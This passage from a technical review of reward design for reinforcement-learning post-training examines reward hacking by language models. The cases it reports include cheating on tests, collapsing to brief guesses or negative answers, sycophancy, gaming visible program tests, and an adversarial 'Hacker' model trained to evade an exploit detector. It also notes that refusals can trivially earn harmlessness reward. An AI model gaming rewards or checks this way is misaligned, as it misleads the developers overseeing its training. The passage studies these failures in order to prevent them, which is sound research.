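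A small calculation suggests why. Suppose the discriminator gives honest attempts 0.5, whether or not they succeed, and always recognizes cheating and gives it 0. Under the sum, cheating gets 1 + 0 = 1, while an honest attempt that succeeds with probability p averages p + 0.5. Cheating therefore gets a higher reward until the model solves more than half of the problems, and it solved about 20% at the start. Under the product, cheating gets 1·0 = 0 and an honest attempt averages 0.5·p, so honest attempts get a higher average reward from the start.

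Training on the product raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated in about 1% of cases. Models trained on the test result alone cheated in more than 96% of cases, even with a KL penalty. The correctness score is flawed here, and the discriminator acts as a gate against its errors. Damani and colleagues caution that the method depends on demonstrations of the desired behavior, though it still worked when a tenth of their demonstrations contained cheating.

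### Hard and soft gates

When the main score is continuous, a developer can gate it softly by multiplying. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, use this to stop models from writing ever longer answers. Their method, GR3, multiplies the task reward R by

S = 1/(1 + α·ℓ/ℓ_mean),

where ℓ is the answer's length, ℓ_mean is the average length in its group and α sets the strength of the penalty. If R is binary, this is the same as a hard gate that penalizes length only in correct answers, because a wrong answer earns zero whatever its length. If R is continuous, one unit of S is worth R units of reward, so brevity counts for little in a poor answer and more in a good one.

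Adding a length term to the reward failed at every strength tested, because the model quickly shortened its answers and its task reward fell. Multiplying the reward by a length term, as GR3 does, avoided this. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GR3 averaged 60.1% with 7,923 tokens per answer, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens for ordinary GRPO.

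Li, Lou and colleagues also tried hard gates for chat, where a reward model supplies R. These gates apply the penalty only when R exceeds a threshold. Every threshold they tested gave a lower task reward than ordinary GRPO, and the answers became too short. They attribute this to the jump in reward at the threshold, which multiplying avoids. For example, with a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.25, raising an answer's R from 0.45 to 0.55 lowers its final reward from 0.45 to 0.30.

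But hard scores are not always worse. Shu and colleagues found that yes-or-no judgments of reasoning worked better than graded ones, by 63.8 to 59.4 on LogicVista. They argue that a judge model can consistently label a step as coherent or not, but can't consistently choose between a score of 0.7 and 0.8. A threshold on a reward model's score has no natural meaning comparable to coherence.

### When almost nothing passes

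As with any product, a group in which every output fails the gate provides no training signal. If each output passes with probability p, a group of eight contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^8. That is 57% at p = 10%, 7.7% at 1% and 0.8% at 0.1%. The problem is worse with an AND, because p is then the probability that an output meets every criterion.

Developers can raise the pass rate before or during training. Shu and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on 400,000 worked examples and removed problems that were trivial or unsolvable. Tu and colleagues supplied solutions to earlier parts of each problem as hints during training and withheld them in the test. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends partial credit when the reward stays at zero, and a correctness gate once the model starts to exploit a reward with several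 parts.

Partial credit reintroduces the risk that the gate was meant to remove, since a model can earn that credit without solving anything. The risk is more serious when partial credit is much easier to get than full credit.

### A model of easy and hard criteria

Li, Woo and colleagues analyze this with a simple model, in which a policy chooses one of three actions for a prompt and is judged on correctness and an auxiliary criterion such as brevity. The first action meets neither criterion. The second, called the shortcut here, always meets the auxiliary criterion and is correct with probability η. In the third, called the attempt, the policy tries to solve the problem. The attempt meets both criteria with probability η. When it does not, it is correct but fails the auxiliary criterion with probability ρ, and otherwise meets neither. A high η means that the criteria are compatible, and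 a high ρ means that the problem is easy.

The table uses η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, so the shortcut meets both criteria 10% of the time and only brevity the other 90%. The attempt meets both criteria 10% of the time, only correctness 81% and neither 9%.

| Reward | Average for the shortcut | Average for the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Equal sum | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
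| AND | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gate, c·(1 + a)/2 | 0.10 | 0.505 |

Their first theorem covers symmetric rules, whose reward stays the same when the two scores are swapped. It also assumes that the reward never falls when a score rises, and that meeting one criterion earns more than meeting neither. Under these assumptions, if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of the shortcut to 1 from any starting point, even if the attempt is far more common at first.

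The proof compares the two actions case by case. With probability η both achieve joint success and earn the same. Otherwise the shortcut always meets one criterion, while the attempt meets one only with probability ρ. A symmetric rule pays equally for either criterion, so the attempt never earns more than the shortcut and sometimes earns less. For a rule f, the average difference is

(1 − η)·(1 − ρ)·(f(1,0) − f(0,0)),

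which is 0.045 for the equal sum in the table. GRPO's advantage never falls when an output's own reward rises, so the shortcut also has the higher expected advantage.

The attempt can lead for a long time before the shortcut overtakes it. The update for each action is proportional to how often the policy already chooses it, so a common action initially grows faster than a rare one. In a calculation that starts with 45% attempts and 5% shortcuts, the attempt gains at first, but the shortcut reaches 99% after 10,235 steps. With other values, this takes a million steps. The theorem also replaces each random update with its average and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

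In this model, the optimizer correctly maximizes the reward it is given. An equally weighted sum gives a brief wrong answer the same reward as a long correct one, and the shortcut more reliably produces one of the two. If the developer's true weights are w_P for correctness and w_A for brevity, the shortcut is the wrong choice only when ρ·w_P exceeds w_A. Most developers who add a brevity bonus to a mathematics reward presumably value correctness enough to meet this condition.

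### How group normalization can cancel a weight

One remedy is to give the easy criterion a smaller weight. In the table, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 put the attempt far ahead. On hard prompts, however, group normalization can cancel the effect of a small weight.

Suppose that none of eight outputs is correct and exactly one is brief. The rewards are seven zeros and one w, where w is the weight on brevity. Their mean is w/8 and their standard deviation, taken over all eight, is w·√7/8. The advantage of the brief output is therefore

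(w − w/8)/(w·√7/8) = √7,

or about 2.65. The weight has dropped out, so a weight of 0.001 encourages the brief guess as strongly as a weight of 0.5. The format score in SAIL-RL could have the same effect despite its weight of 0.1, in any group where no output earns the product and only some have the right format.

Li, Woo and colleagues calculated the largest auxiliary weight, as a fraction of the weight on correctness, at which training selects the attempt. The table gives this fraction when the criteria are incompatible (η = 0). The second column is for Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

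| Success rate ρ | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, attempts common at the start | GRPO, shortcuts common at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A zero means that the shortcut won at every fraction down to 0.001. Dividing by the standard deviation makes weights safer on easy prompts and less safe on hard ones. A training set usually contains both, so a single weight for all prompts has to be safe on the hardest ones, and there may be no such weight above zero.

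Normalizing each score separately, as GDPO does, is not a reliable fix either. In the model, training with MO-GRPO, a similar method, can still lead to the shortcut, although with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight the attempt can persist once η exceeds about 0.18.

Gates also interact with normalization. When every output in a group is correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and normalization scales that difference up to the usual size. Li, Lou and colleagues show that a correct answer longer than the average then gets a negative advantage, however weak the length penalty is. They therefore discard groups in which every output has the highest task reward.

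### The correctness gate

Li, Woo and colleagues propose the reward

f = R_P·(1 + λ·R_A)/(1 + λ),

where R_P is 1 for a correct output, R_A is 1 for one that meets the auxiliary criterion, and λ sets the size of the bonus. A wrong output earns zero, a correct one earns 1/(1 + λ), and an output that meets both criteria earns 1. With λ = 0 only correctness counts. As λ grows, the credit for correctness alone shrinks toward zero and the formula approaches an AND.

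Even so, a gate with a large λ trains differently from an AND under GRPO. In a group with some correct outputs but no joint success, the rewards are 0 and 1/(1 + λ). Normalization cancels the scale, so the correct outputs get the same advantages whether λ is 1 or 1,000. The same effect makes a small auxiliary weight dangerous, but here it preserves the incentive to be correct. Under an AND, every output in that group would earn zero.

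Their second theorem states that for any λ > 0, training with this gate selects the attempt from any starting point, provided that η < 1 and ρ > 0. A brief wrong output always has the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. However, the attempt in this model achieves joint success no more often than the shortcut. The theorem shows that the gate protects correctness, but experiments are needed to determine whether it also makes correct answers briefer.

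The method can also choose the gate by training the model briefly on each score alone and picking the one that moves the model least, measured by KL divergence per token. The idea is that an exploitable score will pull the model toward outputs it would otherwise almost never write. This procedure chose correctness as the gate in every setting tested, but a developer who already knows which criterion matters most does not need it.

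### Correct and brief

In the first experiment, Qwen3 models solved math problems and earned the auxiliary reward for answers under 200 tokens. Short correct solutions exist, so the two criteria are compatible. The table shows results on held-out problems after 500 training steps. Pass@4 is the share of problems the model solves in at least one of four tries, and joint success is the share of individual answers that are both correct and short.

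| Training reward | 1.7B: pass@4 | 1.7B: tokens | 1.7B: joint success | 4B: pass@4 | 4B: tokens | 4B: joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.140 | 479 | 0.6% | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 328 | 4.3% | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 9 | 11.9% | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 40 | 15.4% | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
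| AND (minimum) | 0.142 | 9 | 12.5% | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Gate, λ = 1 | 0.453 | 220 | 16.4% | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

The AND gate did no better than the sum, and both reduced the models' answers to nine-token guesses. When asked for the remainder of 46^925 divided by 21, the small model trained on the sum wrote only a boxed 1, although the answer is 4.

The first theorem does not cover the AND, which gives no reward for brevity alone, but the model still shows the AND's weakness. The AND rewards only answers that are both correct and short. The shortcut and the attempt each produce such an answer with probability η, so both have an average reward of η. A guess that happens to be right gets the same reward as a solution that happens to be short. The 81% of attempts that are correct but long get no reward, even though they are the evidence that the attempt is the better action.

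An AND reward would not favor guessing if guessing and the alternative were equally likely to meet both criteria. In the experiment, however, guessing was by far the easiest way to meet them. Only 0.6% of the small model's initial answers were both correct and short, while a guess is always short and was right about 12% of the time on these problems.

The gate-trained 4B model did better even by the AND's own standard, with joint success in 33.2% of answers against 20.5% for the AND-trained model. As a model moves from long solutions to short ones, it produces correct answers that are still too long, and an AND gives those no reward. At the 1.7B size, the gate's lead in joint success is smaller. Its lead over the sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 is only one percentage point, which is within the evaluation noise of about two points.

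The gate also lowered accuracy on a single try compared with training on correctness alone, from 31.0% to 28.2% for the small model and from 50.3% to 43.8% for the larger one. Wrong answers also became shorter, even though the gate ignores their length. For the small model, 38.6% of all answers were short and wrong. Accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% as λ varied from 0.25 to 4, and joint success stopped rising at λ = 2.

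The experiment's setup also favored guessing more than usual. Training cut responses off at 512 tokens, and the starting models' responses averaged almost that length, so many probably ended before giving an answer. The starting models' accuracy was 6.8% and 4.9%, lower than that of the guesses. Training used no KL penalty except in two extra runs. In those runs, a weak penalty did not prevent the collapse under the summed reward, and a strong one stopped nearly all learning.

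Llama models, which began at about 50% and 55% accuracy on an easier set of problems, did much better with the AND. When short answers were limited to 128 tokens, the models kept an accuracy of 55% to 62% by reasoning within the limit, and at least 93% of their answers were short. At least 48% of their answers must therefore have been both correct and short. The same arithmetic puts the gate's joint success rate between 28% and 62% for the 3B model and between 43% and 63% for the 8B model, so the AND may have matched or beaten it. An AND seems to need a model that already meets both criteria at once fairly often by solving the problem.

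### Correct and negative

The second experiment gave the auxiliary reward to any answer that was a negative number, to imitate a flaw in an automatic grader. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative correct answer, so no output can meet both criteria on the rest.

| Training reward | 1.7B: pass@4 | 1.7B: negative answers | 4B: pass@4 | 4B: negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 3.6% | 0.634 | 3.9% |
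| Equal sum | 0.026 | 99.9% | 0.041 | 100% |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.040 | 99.9% | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| AND (minimum) | 0.387 | 3.9% | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| Gate, λ = 1 | 0.494 | 3.3% | 0.632 | 4.1% |

Under the sum, both models answered almost every problem with a negative number. A small auxiliary weight prevented this in the larger model but not in the smaller one, where weights from 0.1 to 0.5 all led to the same collapse at different times. The AND gave no training signal on about 95% of the problems. The smaller model learned slowly from the remaining 5%, while the larger one apparently learned that negative numbers were rewarded and applied this everywhere. The gate matched training on correctness alone, which is the best possible result when the other criterion should have no influence.

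Accuracy can collapse late in training. In the same setting, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the sum performed about as well as the correctness-only model for most of training before its accuracy fell to 4.4%, so the sum would have looked safe in a shorter run.

Li, Woo and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming tasks, where the auxiliary reward was for fast programs. With the sum, models wrote programs that ran quickly but gave wrong answers, and pass@4 for the 4B model fell to 0.350, compared with 0.593 for correctness alone and 0.595 for the gate. The gate did only slightly better than the sum at producing programs that were both correct and faster than a reference solution (21.5% against 20.1% for the 4B model). The researchers did not test an AND on these tasks.

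All the auxiliary criteria in these experiments were synthetic and binary, and each was much easier to meet than correctness. The gate also requires one criterion that clearly comes first. Helpfulness and harmlessness have no such order, and a refusal meets the harmlessness criterion with almost no effort. If harmlessness is the gate in the model above, the easy criterion is rewarded by itself. The shortcut then receives η + (1 − η)/(1 + λ) and the attempt only η, so training would select refusals.

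## Strong optimization against learned scores

In the gate experiments, the scores were correct. The nine-token guesses that some models learned to write were short, and a few were right. But learned scores can be wrong, and a strong enough optimizer finds outputs that score well because of the errors. Applying a concave function to the scores or multiplying them together reduces the reward gained from some of these errors but has no effect on others.

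### How researchers measure overoptimization

Measuring overoptimization requires a judgment of quality that training does not optimize. Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

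If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score closely followed

- d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n sampling
- d·(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects the early gains and β how quickly errors in the proxy erode them. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The second returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so equal KL divergence does not mean the two methods have optimized equally strongly.

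Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Aouad and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The scaling formula that fitted well contains the number of comparisons M only as √(log M), which grows by just 40% when M rises from 600 to 300,000. More data of the same kind therefore seems to add little room for optimization.

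Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without raising the gold score, so its effect was like that of stopping early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random noise alone would not make quality fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy is, on average, a gain in the gold score, so stronger selection still improves quality. A decline suggests that the proxy gives its highest scores to worse outputs.

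### Two ways an AND can fail

An exploit is an output that a reward model rates much higher than it deserves. Some exploits raise one score while lowering another. For example, an answer might score higher on helpfulness by giving confident details that the harmlessness model rates as dangerous. An AND-like rule works well against these exploits because the low score holds the total down, whereas in a weighted sum the inflated score can make up for the low one.

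The rule fails if the scores share an error, as when confident wording impresses both reward models.

It also fails if an optimizer can exploit one score without lowering the others. For example, formatting an answer as a list may raise its helpfulness score and leave its harmlessness score unchanged. Any rule that increases with each score will then rank the list higher, and the choice of rule affects only how much higher.

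### A ceiling on the gain from an exploit

The log-sigmoid sum limits this gain. It is the logarithm of a product of probabilities, so it can never be above zero. Suppose the scores give an honest output a joint probability p of meeting every criterion, and the reward models rate an exploit as perfect. The honest output's reward is log p and the exploit's is at most 0. Under the ideal KL-penalized solution, training therefore multiplies the odds of the exploit relative to the honest output by at most

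exp((0 − log p)/γ) = p^(−1/γ).

If an honest output has a 0.9 chance of meeting each of two criteria, p is 0.81, so the limit is 1.23 at γ = 1 and 8.2 at γ = 0.1. A weighted sum of the raw scores has no limit. The table shows the factor by which training raises the exploit's relative odds. The raw sum uses weights of 0.5.

| Exploit's score on both criteria | Log-sigmoid, γ = 1 | Log-sigmoid, γ = 0.1 | Raw sum, γ = 1 | Raw sum, γ = 0.1 |
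|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.12 | 3.1 | 2.2 | about 3,100 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 7.2 | 16 | 1.5 × 10^12 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 8.2 | about 2,400 | 8 × 10^33 |
| No limit on the score | 1.23 | 8.2 | no limit | no limit |

The Inada transformation falls in between. With a curvature of 1 and a threshold of zero, a component with a score r above the threshold adds ln(r + 1). At a KL penalty strength of 1, a score of 10 multiplies the odds by 11, compared with about 22,000 for the raw score. The factor has no upper limit, but it grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially.

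The ceiling's protection depends on the KL penalty. In Wang and colleagues' joint runs, γ ranged from about 0.106 to 0.014, which puts the limit for p = 0.81 between 7 and about 3,000,000. At the weakest penalty, an exploit that the starting model produces a million times less often than the honest output could still become more common than the honest output.

The ceiling also rises as p falls. If ten criteria each have a 0.9 chance, p is 0.35 and the ceiling at γ = 0.1 is about 38,000. On a hard prompt whose best honest answer has p = 0.1, the ceiling is 10 billion. Exploits can therefore gain the most on long checklists and on prompts the model can't yet answer well.

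### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

If the reward has no ceiling, a KL penalty may give no protection. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as true quality plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extremely high values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves any desired average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. When the error causes the heavy tail and true quality is light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the starting model.

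The proof constructs a policy that raises the probability of a few outputs with enormous rewards. Suppose that 1/t³ of the starting model's outputs score above t, and the new policy raises this share to 10/t. These outputs then add at least 10 to the average reward, whatever t is. With t = 1,000, they make up 1% of outputs and the KL divergence is about 0.15. With t = 100,000, they make up 0.01% and the KL divergence is 0.0024. More extreme exploits can therefore add the same reward while being rarer, which reduces the KL penalty.

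This strategy stops working under the log-sigmoid sum. Replacing 1% of outputs that have p = 0.81 with apparently perfect ones raises the average reward by at most 0.002, and replacing 0.01% raises it by at most 0.00002. A ceiling on good scores is enough to prevent this failure, and Kwa and colleagues confirm that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents it.

However, the bound has to apply to each output's reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a bounded function to the average reward does not solve the problem, because a rare output with an enormous score can still raise the average. The Nash product of a policy's average scores has the same weakness. They also warn that bounding can misrepresent the goal. For example, a trading agent would lose its incentive to pursue huge gains and avoid huge losses. Under the log-sigmoid transform, huge gains add almost nothing, but large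 failures still count in full.

Scores from real reward models may not be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences from a chat model with one of them, Starling 7B. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed. They also searched for sequences that Starling rated highly. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of outputs would add 13.35 units of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. They did not search every possible sequence, so more extreme scores may exist.

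If heavy tails don't explain why overoptimization is common, something else must. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality keeps improving as the penalty weakens if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They think independence fails in practice, and give an example in which only outputs of ordinary quality, between −1 and 1, have errors. Selecting for ever higher scores then picks outputs from this range, so their quality never exceeds 1. A ceiling helps less with such errors because, although it stops rewarding the most extreme scores, it can't separate a good output from an overrated one with the same score.

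### Fewer shortcuts with the log-sigmoid transform

Wang and colleagues tested the transform on helpfulness and harmlessness separately before combining them, so these runs show its effect on exploitation without the logical AND that comes from combining rewards. They used a larger reward model to judge whether an answer beat the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. They also prompted a PaLM 2 model to compare the answers directly with the starting model's. The transformed reward did better than the raw one on both measures and at every KL divergence.

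At matched KL divergence, training on the transformed reward produced fewer answers with very low scores and fewer with very high ones. This follows from the formula, whose slope is steep below the reference and almost flat far above it. The very high scores were also the least reliable. Wang and colleagues compared the training scores with those of the larger reward model and found that the transform reduced overoptimization most clearly among high-scoring answers.

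Wang and colleagues also counted two shortcuts. Models trained on the raw helpfulness score often formatted their answers as lists, and models trained on the raw harmlessness score often told users to consult a professional. Both were much less common with the transform. To count the second, they searched for words such as "therapist", "doctor" and "lawyer". Because they picked these words from the outputs of a model trained on the raw score, the count could miss different shortcuts that the transformed reward encourages. The judges' results are therefore better evidence, particularly those from PaLM 2, which was not trained on the same comparisons as the reward models.

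Training on the sum of raw scores led to worse exploitation than training on one score. The language model pushed its harmlessness score very high, then exploited the helpfulness reward model more heavily to keep its helpfulness score up as well. This probably contributed to the weighted sum's decline at high KL divergence in the joint experiment.

### A test in which the log-sigmoid transform lost its gains

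*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* reports a less favorable result from comparing ways of reshaping a single reward on Gemma2-2B, trained with PPO on about 33,000 examples. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs, and the KL penalty strength was only 0.005. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the results after one pass through the data.

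The win rates below are against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, and are adjusted for the advantage of longer answers. MT-Bench rates two-turn conversations from 0 to 10.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Score clipped around its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
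| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Min–max scaling | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| Logistic function | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

The model trained on the unshaped score wrote long and sometimes meaningless answers. One such model, asked for slides on chips in aerospace, produced a string of technical and cosmic phrases. The model trained with the log-sigmoid did not collapse in this way, but its win rate on test prompts fell during training while its reward score kept rising, and it finished at about the level of the starting model. Its MT-Bench score was slightly higher than at the start, and its win rate without the length correction was 53.8%.

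One possible reason is that the log-sigmoid has no lower bound. An output 10 units below its reference gets a reward of −10, whereas the logistic function keeps every reward between 0 and 1. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and a few very low rewards can destabilize its predictions and the resulting updates. Consistent with this, the logistic function helped less under GRPO, which has no critic. But the lower bound can't be the only factor, because the clipped reward was bounded on both sides and did worst. Its upper limit was tied to the running mean, so that limit could rise with the scores.

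The reference scores also differed. The log-sigmoid used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, while the logistic function used ten sampled answers. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2, an output with an 80% chance of beating an average answer is still 0.7 units below the 85th percentile. At that point the log-sigmoid's slope is about 0.67, two thirds of its maximum, and the logistic function's slope is 0.16. The log-sigmoid therefore gave about four times as much incentive to raise the score further, even though the reward model's probabilities became unreliable above this level in these experiments.

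A third possibility is that some methods optimized the reward more strongly than others. Min–max scaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range. If the range stayed at 20 units, the ideal policy would be the same as with the raw score and a KL penalty 20 times as strong. In the paper's experiments, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate of a model trained on unshaped scores. A linear function that only shrinks the scores came close to the best result, which suggests that scale mattered at least as much as curvature.

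The ceiling offered little protection at such a weak penalty. With γ = 0.005, an exploit rated perfect can gain a factor of 1.4 billion over an honest output with p = 0.9. The limit for the logistic function is hardly stricter, at exp(0.1/0.005), or about 485 million. The large difference in results therefore probably comes from the course of training, not the ideal solutions.

These findings do not contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who trained models at many penalty strengths and compared them at the same KL divergence. Their weakest penalty for transformed helpfulness was about 0.02, four times as strong as the one used here, though the reward models' scales may differ. Together, the two studies suggest that the log-sigmoid delays and softens overoptimization, but they do not show that it prevents overoptimization under a very weak penalty.

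The logistic function does not always prevent a late decline in win rate. With Llama3.1-8B and GRPO, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 late in training under the unshaped score, while under the logistic function it fell only to about 0.62. With Qwen3-4B-Base and GRPO, neither reward led to sustained overoptimization, and the final win rate was slightly higher with the unshaped score (0.84) than with the logistic function (0.81). *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* describes the main benefit as a longer period in which a developer can safely stop training, since the best checkpoint was only slightly better than without shaping.

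A developer with several criteria also cannot simply add logistic scores, because the sum is the expected number of criteria an output meets, not the probability that it meets them all. With two criteria, an output certain to pass one and fail the other totals 1, and so does an output with an even chance of passing each. The probability of passing both is 0 for the first output and, if the judgments are independent, 0.25 for the second. Multiplying the logistic scores instead estimates this joint probability and keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

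### Errors that several scores share

An ensemble applies several reward models to the same criterion, while an AND combines different criteria. Both depend on the scores not being wrong about the same outputs. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argued that ensembles are an effective defense against overoptimization. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reached a more cautious conclusion after training 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining runs and fine-tuning each five times with different random seeds.

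The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data but disagreed about outputs that training had optimized. Given 16 answers to a prompt, two models from different pretraining runs chose different best answers more than half the time. Ensembles of five did better than single models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Taking the minimum of the five scores, the most AND-like way to combine them, did worse than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus a standard deviation.

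Some exploits worked against every ensemble because all its reward models made the same mistake. Models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their mean is

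σ²·(1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J).

As the number of judges J grows, the variance of their average approaches ρσ², so adding judges never removes the shared part. In one test with real reward models, averaging four judges reduced the variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would, which corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.56.

The judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If they all overrate confident answers by one point, their scores are the same as if confident answers really were one point better. Disagreement shows only the errors that differ between judges, which largely cancel in the mean. Afrin and Shihab therefore conclude that detecting shared errors requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions.

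They also compared six ways to combine five judges' scores when choosing among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. No rule was clearly better than the plain mean at finding correct answers. The minimum selected a correct answer on 10.8% of 120 test prompts and the mean on 10.0%, a difference of one prompt. The language model solved a problem on only 3% of attempts, so the test could have missed moderate differences.

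Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how these rules are related. They imagine an adversary that can shift weight toward the lower of several possible scores for an output, at a cost measured by KL divergence. If the cost has the same strength γ as the KL penalty in training, the worst-case reward is

−γ·log(average of e^(−r/γ)).

This is the smooth minimum with k = 1/γ, apart from a constant. A very strong penalty gives the mean and a very weak one gives the minimum. If the possible scores follow a normal distribution, the expression equals the mean minus variance/(2γ). The formula that approximates an AND across criteria therefore also gives a cautious estimate of the score on a single criterion, and the estimate becomes more cautious as the penalty weakens.

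Suppose eight reward models give an output 5 and two give it −5, so that the mean is 3 and the variance is 16.

| γ | Worst-case reward | Mean minus variance/(2γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.05 | 2.20 |
| 1 | −3.39 | −5.00 |
| 0.5 | −4.20 | −13.00 |

In the last row, the variance penalty takes the reward below −5, the lowest score any model gave. At γ = 1, it takes only two models that disagree with the rest to stop this exploit. But if all ten had given the exploit a 5, every version of the rule would return 5.

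### Stopping before the scores become unreliable

Another response is to stop optimizing a score once it is no longer reliable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists bounded rewards, stronger regularization and early stopping as ways to limit optimization against an imperfect score. In 2023, Ted Moskovitz and colleagues proposed setting a separate threshold for each component of a composite reward.

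*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied a threshold method to a single learned reward. It first trained models without a KL penalty and plotted the learned score against a gold model's score to find the point beyond which quality falls. It did this over several runs and used the most conservative point as the threshold. The final run trained the model to stay close to the starting model while bringing the average score to that threshold.

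With several components, such a constrained method maximizes

−KL + μ1·(V1 − θ1) + … + μn·(Vn − θn),

where V_i is the policy's average score on component i and θ_i is its threshold. Training adjusts each weight μ_i, raising it while the average is below the threshold and lowering it once the average is above. If the average has to match the threshold exactly, the weight can become negative, and training then pushes the score back down. A log-sigmoid never does this, because a higher score always earns at least slightly more.

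Like the Nash product, though, these thresholds apply to averages, so individual outputs can still fail. Wang and colleagues point out that finding the thresholds also requires measuring true quality. A threshold found for one component alone may also be too high for joint training. In their experiments, the helpfulness model was easier to exploit when the reward included harmlessness.

Some constrained methods instead use thresholds as minimums. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets one for each secondary objective. A minimum keeps training from neglecting an objective, but an exploit that inflates the objective's score can also satisfy it.

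### Multiplying by an exploit detector

If the scores share an error, a developer can add a factor that detects exploitation. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train such a detector in a contest between two models. A language model called the Hacker is trained to earn a high score from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. A small classifier called the Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability A that an answer is genuine.

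The Auditor's genuine examples are answers that people preferred and that also passed a check specific to the task. Its examples of exploitation come from the Hacker, but only if they score higher than the preferred answer and differ from the rejected answer in an unusual direction inside the reward model. After this contest, the Auditor stays fixed and the main model trains on

R·A^g,

where R is the learned score and g sets the severity of the gate.

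The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing visible program tests by cheating. The last column shows the share of programs that pass hidden tests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
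| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Mean of a reward model ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Reward multiplied by the Auditor's estimate | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The gate reduced exploitation more than the ensemble did and kept nearly all of the helpfulness gain. Retraining the reward model on the same exploits helped less, so the improvement does not come only from the extra data. Results were similar for two other models and for a test of excessive length.

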